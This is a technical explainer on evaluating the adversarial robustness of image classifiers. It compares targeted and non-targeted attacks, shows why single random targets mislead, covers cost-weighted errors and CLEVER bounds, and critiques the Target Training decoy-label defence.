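The best clue is that accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.7% at a confidence of κ = 40, which means at least 140 of the 10,000 test images went from a wrong label to the correct one. A targeted attack should not raise accuracy whether it succeeds or fails, because a successful attack gives the image a wrong label and a failed one can return the image unchanged.

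A rise of this size could come from mistakenly passing the random label to the attack as the label to avoid instead of the label to reach. The network would already give most images a different label. But it misclassifies about 1,570 images, and for roughly 170 of them the random label would be the one it outputs. The attack would push these images to another label, often the correct one. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the slight fall in accuracy at κ = 0. The number of images that reached their targets could settle the matter, but Lindqvist doesn't report it.

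Some of the non-targeted runs look wrong too. The L∞ version of the attack left an MNIST network with 94.2% accuracy, although Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack succeeded on every MNIST image.

Lindqvist's results for PGD on CIFAR-10 are more plausible, because PGD limits the size of the perturbation. With a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy was 44.9% with random targets and 10.9% without a target. PGD can't produce some of the random target labels within that limit.

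### A weak search can exaggerate the difference

Carlini and Wagner also tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. They tried different step sizes and counted a failure only if none produced the target label. The table gives its success rates, with those of the iterative version, which takes many small steps:

| Dataset | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
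|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one step | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| MNIST | iterative | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | one step | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | iterative | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | one step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet | iterative | 100% | 99% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the one-step attack reached 2% of random targets and the iterative attack reached 99%. The labels were therefore reachable, but seldom in a straight line along the signs of the first gradient. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack with random targets would have seen an undefended network withstand 98% of attacks.

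### What to test, and what to claim

A claim of 60% robust accuracy at some budget means that, for 60% of the images, no perturbation within that budget produces a wrong label. A successful attack on any label can refute this, but failed attacks on one label can't establish it, because other wrong labels may still be reachable. The claim should therefore withstand both non-targeted attacks and targeted attacks that count any misclassification as a success.

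A successful targeted attack is more impressive than a non-targeted one because the attacker both causes an error and chooses which one. Defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then made distilled networks output every target label they tried, including the hardest one for each image. Their attacks did need larger perturbations on distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance for a random target label rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

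The 2019 guidelines recommend using both kinds of attack and stating which was used. Carlini and colleagues accept that a non-targeted attack is easier in theory, but note that targeting each wrong label in turn can work better in practice, as AutoAttack's results later confirmed. They explain that the two searches can behave differently because many non-targeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another.

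With cross-entropy loss, a non-targeted attack raises −log p_y, whose derivative with respect to the correct label's logit is p_y − 1. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999999, this derivative is only −0.000001. A targeted attack on the same image still has a large gradient to follow, because −log p_t is steep when the target is improbable.

Lindqvist's appendix may show a non-targeted attack missing adversarial examples that a targeted attack finds. It reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 76.2% accuracy under non-targeted PGD but only 34.5% under PGD with random targets. If both figures describe the same trained network, the non-targeted search missed an adversarial example within the perturbation budget for at least 41.7% of the test images. The 76.2% figure is suspicious in any case, because much larger networks had only 45% to 60% accuracy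 under AutoAttack's targeted runs.

### Why random targets mislead

Evaluators often give each image one randomly chosen target, which is cheaper than trying them all. Suppose a classifier with ten labels correctly labels 100 images, and an exact attack on each of the nine wrong labels succeeds on 20 of them. Random targets then give an expected robust accuracy of 80%. The true figure depends on which images fall to which targets:

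- If all nine attacks succeed on the same 20 images, robust accuracy is 80%.
- If five of the attacks succeed on five separate groups of 20, every image falls to at least one of them, and robust accuracy is 0%.
- If success on one target is independent of success on the others, the expected robust accuracy is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

If attacks with random targets succeed at a rate s on a model with K labels, the share of images that can be broken is between s and (K − 1)s, capped at 100%. With ten labels and s = 5%, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, every image could be breakable even if the success rate is just over 0.1%. A low success rate with random targets therefore gives almost no information about the robustness of an ImageNet classifier, even if every search is exact.

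The logit-pairing model discussed earlier shows the same problem in terms of distance. At an L2 budget of 0.3, a non-targeted attack would succeed on more than half the images and a targeted one on fewer than half.

To avoid this, an evaluator should combine the results image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any set of attacks.

### Are some errors harmless?

One objection to non-targeted evaluation is that it counts harmless errors. If a photo app confuses two breeds of dog, the mistake probably does not matter for security. This objection is serious for ImageNet because most of the adversarial examples made from canine photographs in the transfer tests described earlier received another canine label.

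One reply is to define a set of unacceptable labels, as described earlier, and measure the distance to that set. A guarantee against all errors covers the harmful ones, but a model can be secure against harmful errors without being secure against every error. Non-targeted results can therefore make a model look less secure than its users need it to be.

In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues note, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. If the classifier also names the family of each malicious program, a non-targeted attack may only change the label from one malware family to another. The relevant test is therefore a targeted attack with "benign" as the target.

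An evaluator looking for harmful errors needs an attack that ignores harmless labels and keeps searching. An ordinary non-targeted attack stops at the first wrong label it finds, so discarding the harmless results afterward can miss a harmful label only slightly farther away. An attack with random targets is also inadequate, because it mixes harmful labels with harmless ones and tries only one for each image.

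A second reply is to weight each pair of correct and wrong labels by how serious the error is, so that an error and its reverse can have different weights. Luo, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* that a car that reads a "yield" sign as "stop" causes little trouble, while the reverse error could cause a serious accident. A missed disease also usually matters more to a patient than a false alarm.

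Let C(y, t) be the cost of giving label t to an input whose correct label is y. The most damage an attacker can do to x within a budget ε is

max { C(y, t) : label t is reachable within ε },

or zero if no wrong label is reachable. If every error costs 1, the average of this quantity over a test set is one minus robust accuracy. If only one target has a nonzero cost, the problem is a targeted attack.

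Take the stop sign described earlier, and suppose its errors have these costs:

| Wrong label | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.3 | 5 |
| No entry | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed limit 50 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Speed limit 30 | 0.8 | 8 |

The possible damage is 0 for budgets below 0.3, 5 for budgets between 0.3 and 0.6, and 10 for budgets above 0.6. The non-targeted distance gives only the 0.3 threshold.

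Luo and colleagues train a network to account for how harmful each error is. Standard cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it doesn't distinguish one wrong label from another. They add a term that multiplies the probability of each wrong label by an adjustable weight for that pair of correct and wrong labels. Their algorithm raises the weight of the most harmful pair until accuracy on ordinary images drops too far, then moves on to the next. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of labels. The German road-sign dataset in their experiments has 43 labels and therefore 1,806 pairs.

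Their measures of success have the same weakness as random targets. For each pair of classes i and j, they calculate the share of images from class i that keep their correct label under an attack aimed at j. Training aims to raise either a weighted average of these shares or the lowest share. In the earlier example with nine targets, suppose each attack succeeds on a fifth of the images in every class and leaves the correct label in place on the rest. Both measures are then 80%, even though an attacker who can choose the target for each image might succeed on every image. Costs solve the problem of harmless errors only if the evaluator finds the most costly label the attacker can reach for each image, then averages those costs.

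### Attacks may skip labels, but guarantees may not

An attack that succeeds after trying only a few targets gives a valid upper bound on the non-targeted distance d(x), but a guarantee of robustness requires a lower bound for every wrong label. Suppose someone has proved lower bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 on the targeted distances for two of an image's three wrong labels. Without a bound for the third, d(x) could still be 0.01. If the third has a lower bound of 0.7, then d(x) is at least 0.4, the smallest of the three bounds.

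Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, build a robustness score called CLEVER on this rule. For a wrong label t, let g_t = z_y − z_t be the amount by which the correct label's logit exceeds that of t. If g_t can't change by more than L_t for each unit of distance, it can't reach zero before the input has moved a distance of g_t(x)/L_t. The number L_t is called a Lipschitz constant. The non-targeted guarantee is the smallest of these targeted ones:

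d(x) ≥ min over t ≠ y of g_t(x)/L_t

For the three-label linear classifier used earlier, the gaps at (0, 0) are 1 for label 2 and 2 for label 3, and the Lipschitz constants are 1 and 4, respectively. Dividing each gap by its constant gives bounds of 1 and 0.5, and the smaller bound equals the non-targeted distance.

On a curved function, the bound is usually lower than the true distance. For a neural network, Weng and colleagues take L_t to be the steepest slope of g_t within some radius R of the input, so the guarantee can't exceed R. In the one-dimensional DeepFool example, the correct label's logit was 0 and the wrong label's was 2x − x² − 0.75. At x = 0, the gap is 0.75 and the true distance is 0.5. With R = 0.5, the steepest slope is 3, so the bound is 0.25. That slope occurs at x = −0.5, on the side away from the decision boundary, but L_t covers both sides of the input. No choice of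 R gives a bound above about 0.29.

The steepest slope of a neural network is hard to compute, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points within the radius, keeps the steepest slope in each batch, fits a distribution with an upper limit to those 500 values, and uses the fitted limit as L_t. For ten labels, the non-targeted score needs nine of these estimates, or about 4.6 million gradients per image, and for 1,000 labels it would need about 511 million gradients.

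This probably explains why Weng and colleagues report non-targeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they scored three targets for each image: a random label, the least likely label and the runner-up. The smallest of these three scores doesn't cover the other 996 labels, and the runner-up isn't necessarily the nearest.

On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average non-targeted CLEVER score was 0.072 in L2, and Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195. If the score were a true lower bound, the average minimum distance would lie between these two numbers.

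But the score is only an estimate of a lower bound. A true lower bound cannot exceed the distance of an adversarial example that an attack has found. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, the score exceeded that distance for 15% to 25% of images in L2, depending on the target. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the runner-up label was 0.599, although the attack reached that label at an average distance of 0.262. The score may also be too high for other images, where the attack did not find a close enough example to show it.

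Underestimating the steepest slope makes the CLEVER score too high, and the sampling may be part of the cause. The points were drawn evenly from an L2 ball of radius 5 around the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions about 99.8% of the points lie more than 4.99 from the centre. CLEVER therefore samples almost nothing at the distances where adversarial examples occur, and it can miss a steep slope close to the image.

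Verification programs avoid this problem by proving their bounds. In the Reluplex experiments, if all nine searches for an image finish, the smallest of the nine proven distances is the non-targeted distance. If one search runs out of time, the smallest of the other eight is only an upper bound, like the result of an attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but warn that verifying even a modest network is often intractable, and that a proof about certain test images doesn't cover others.

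### Target Training and its decoy labels

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) proposed Target Training, a defence that exploits the way minimal-distance attacks search. The network has twice as many outputs as there are labels, so a ten-label classifier has 20. During training, every image appears twice, once with its correct label i and once with a decoy label, i + 10. Because the two copies are identical, the network learns to divide its probability between the two labels. To classify an image, it adds each label's probability to that of its decoy and returns the label with the largest sum.

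An attack on the 20 outputs therefore finds a "wrong" label very close to the original image. In Lindqvist's sample of ten MNIST digits, the correct label had a probability between 0.43 and 0.78 before the attack, and the decoy had almost all of the remaining probability. For two of the digits, the decoy already had the higher probability. After the attack, the two probabilities were nearly equal for every digit. The attack had stopped at the border between a label and its decoy, and the classifier still returned the correct answer.

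The attack solves its minimization problem well, but its set of target labels includes a decoy that should be excluded. The 20-output network counts the decoy as a wrong label at a distance near zero, so the decoy determines the minimum. In the classifier actually used, the decoy stands for the correct label, so reaching it shouldn't count as a success. A better search only finds the decoy more reliably. When Lindqvist increased the attack from 1,000 to 100,000 iterations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.6% to 86.2%. Lindqvist takes this as a sign that the defence works, but we would equally expect it from an attack aimed at the wrong labels.

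Removing the decoy from the target set is most of the correction. Suppose the correct label and its decoy each have probability 0.3, and another label has 0.4 while its decoy has none. The largest single output now belongs to a wrong label, but the classifier adds each label's probability to its decoy's, so it compares 0.6 with 0.4 and still answers correctly. To attack the classifier in use, the search has to make some wrong label's sum larger than the correct label's.

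Lindqvist's second paper contains evidence of what happens then. It tests attacks on the full classifier, with its ten sums, and on a copy that stops at the 20 outputs. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under non-targeted attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Target Training, full classifier attacked | Target Training, 20 outputs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2, κ = 0 | 8.5% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
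| Carlini and Wagner, L2, κ = 40 | 7.9% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepFool | 8.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 23.6% | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| PGD | 10.9% | 7.1% | 76.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 17.6% | 72.0% | 72.1% |

Lindqvist presents the last column as an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, but the decoys can divert the search in this version. When PGD and the L∞ attack were run on the full classifier, accuracy fell slightly below that of the undefended network. Lindqvist attributes the PGD result to the network's small size, but the same architecture kept 76.3% accuracy when PGD attacked the 20 outputs.

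The first three rows are nearly the same in the last two columns. The attacks in those rows came from a different software library, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack works on logits. The ten sums have no logits of their own, so the library may have used the logits of the 20 outputs in both tests. If so, the accuracies of about 85% come from attacks that never searched for an error in the classifier's actual answer.

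The fast gradient sign result is about 72% in both columns, which doesn't fit this explanation. However, for attacks that don't minimise distance, Lindqvist replaces the duplicate images with adversarial examples from the attack under test. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can adapt to the particular attack it was trained on, and that many defences stop the one-step fast gradient sign attack almost completely.

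The first Target Training paper concedes that targeted attacks could defeat the defence and excludes them from its threat model, the set of attacks the defence is meant to resist. The second paper includes them in its threat model, but uses non-targeted attacks for its main evaluation because targeted attacks had seemed weak against undefended networks. In the appendix's targeted tests, the Target Training network kept 21.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with random targets, while the undefended network kept 44.9%.
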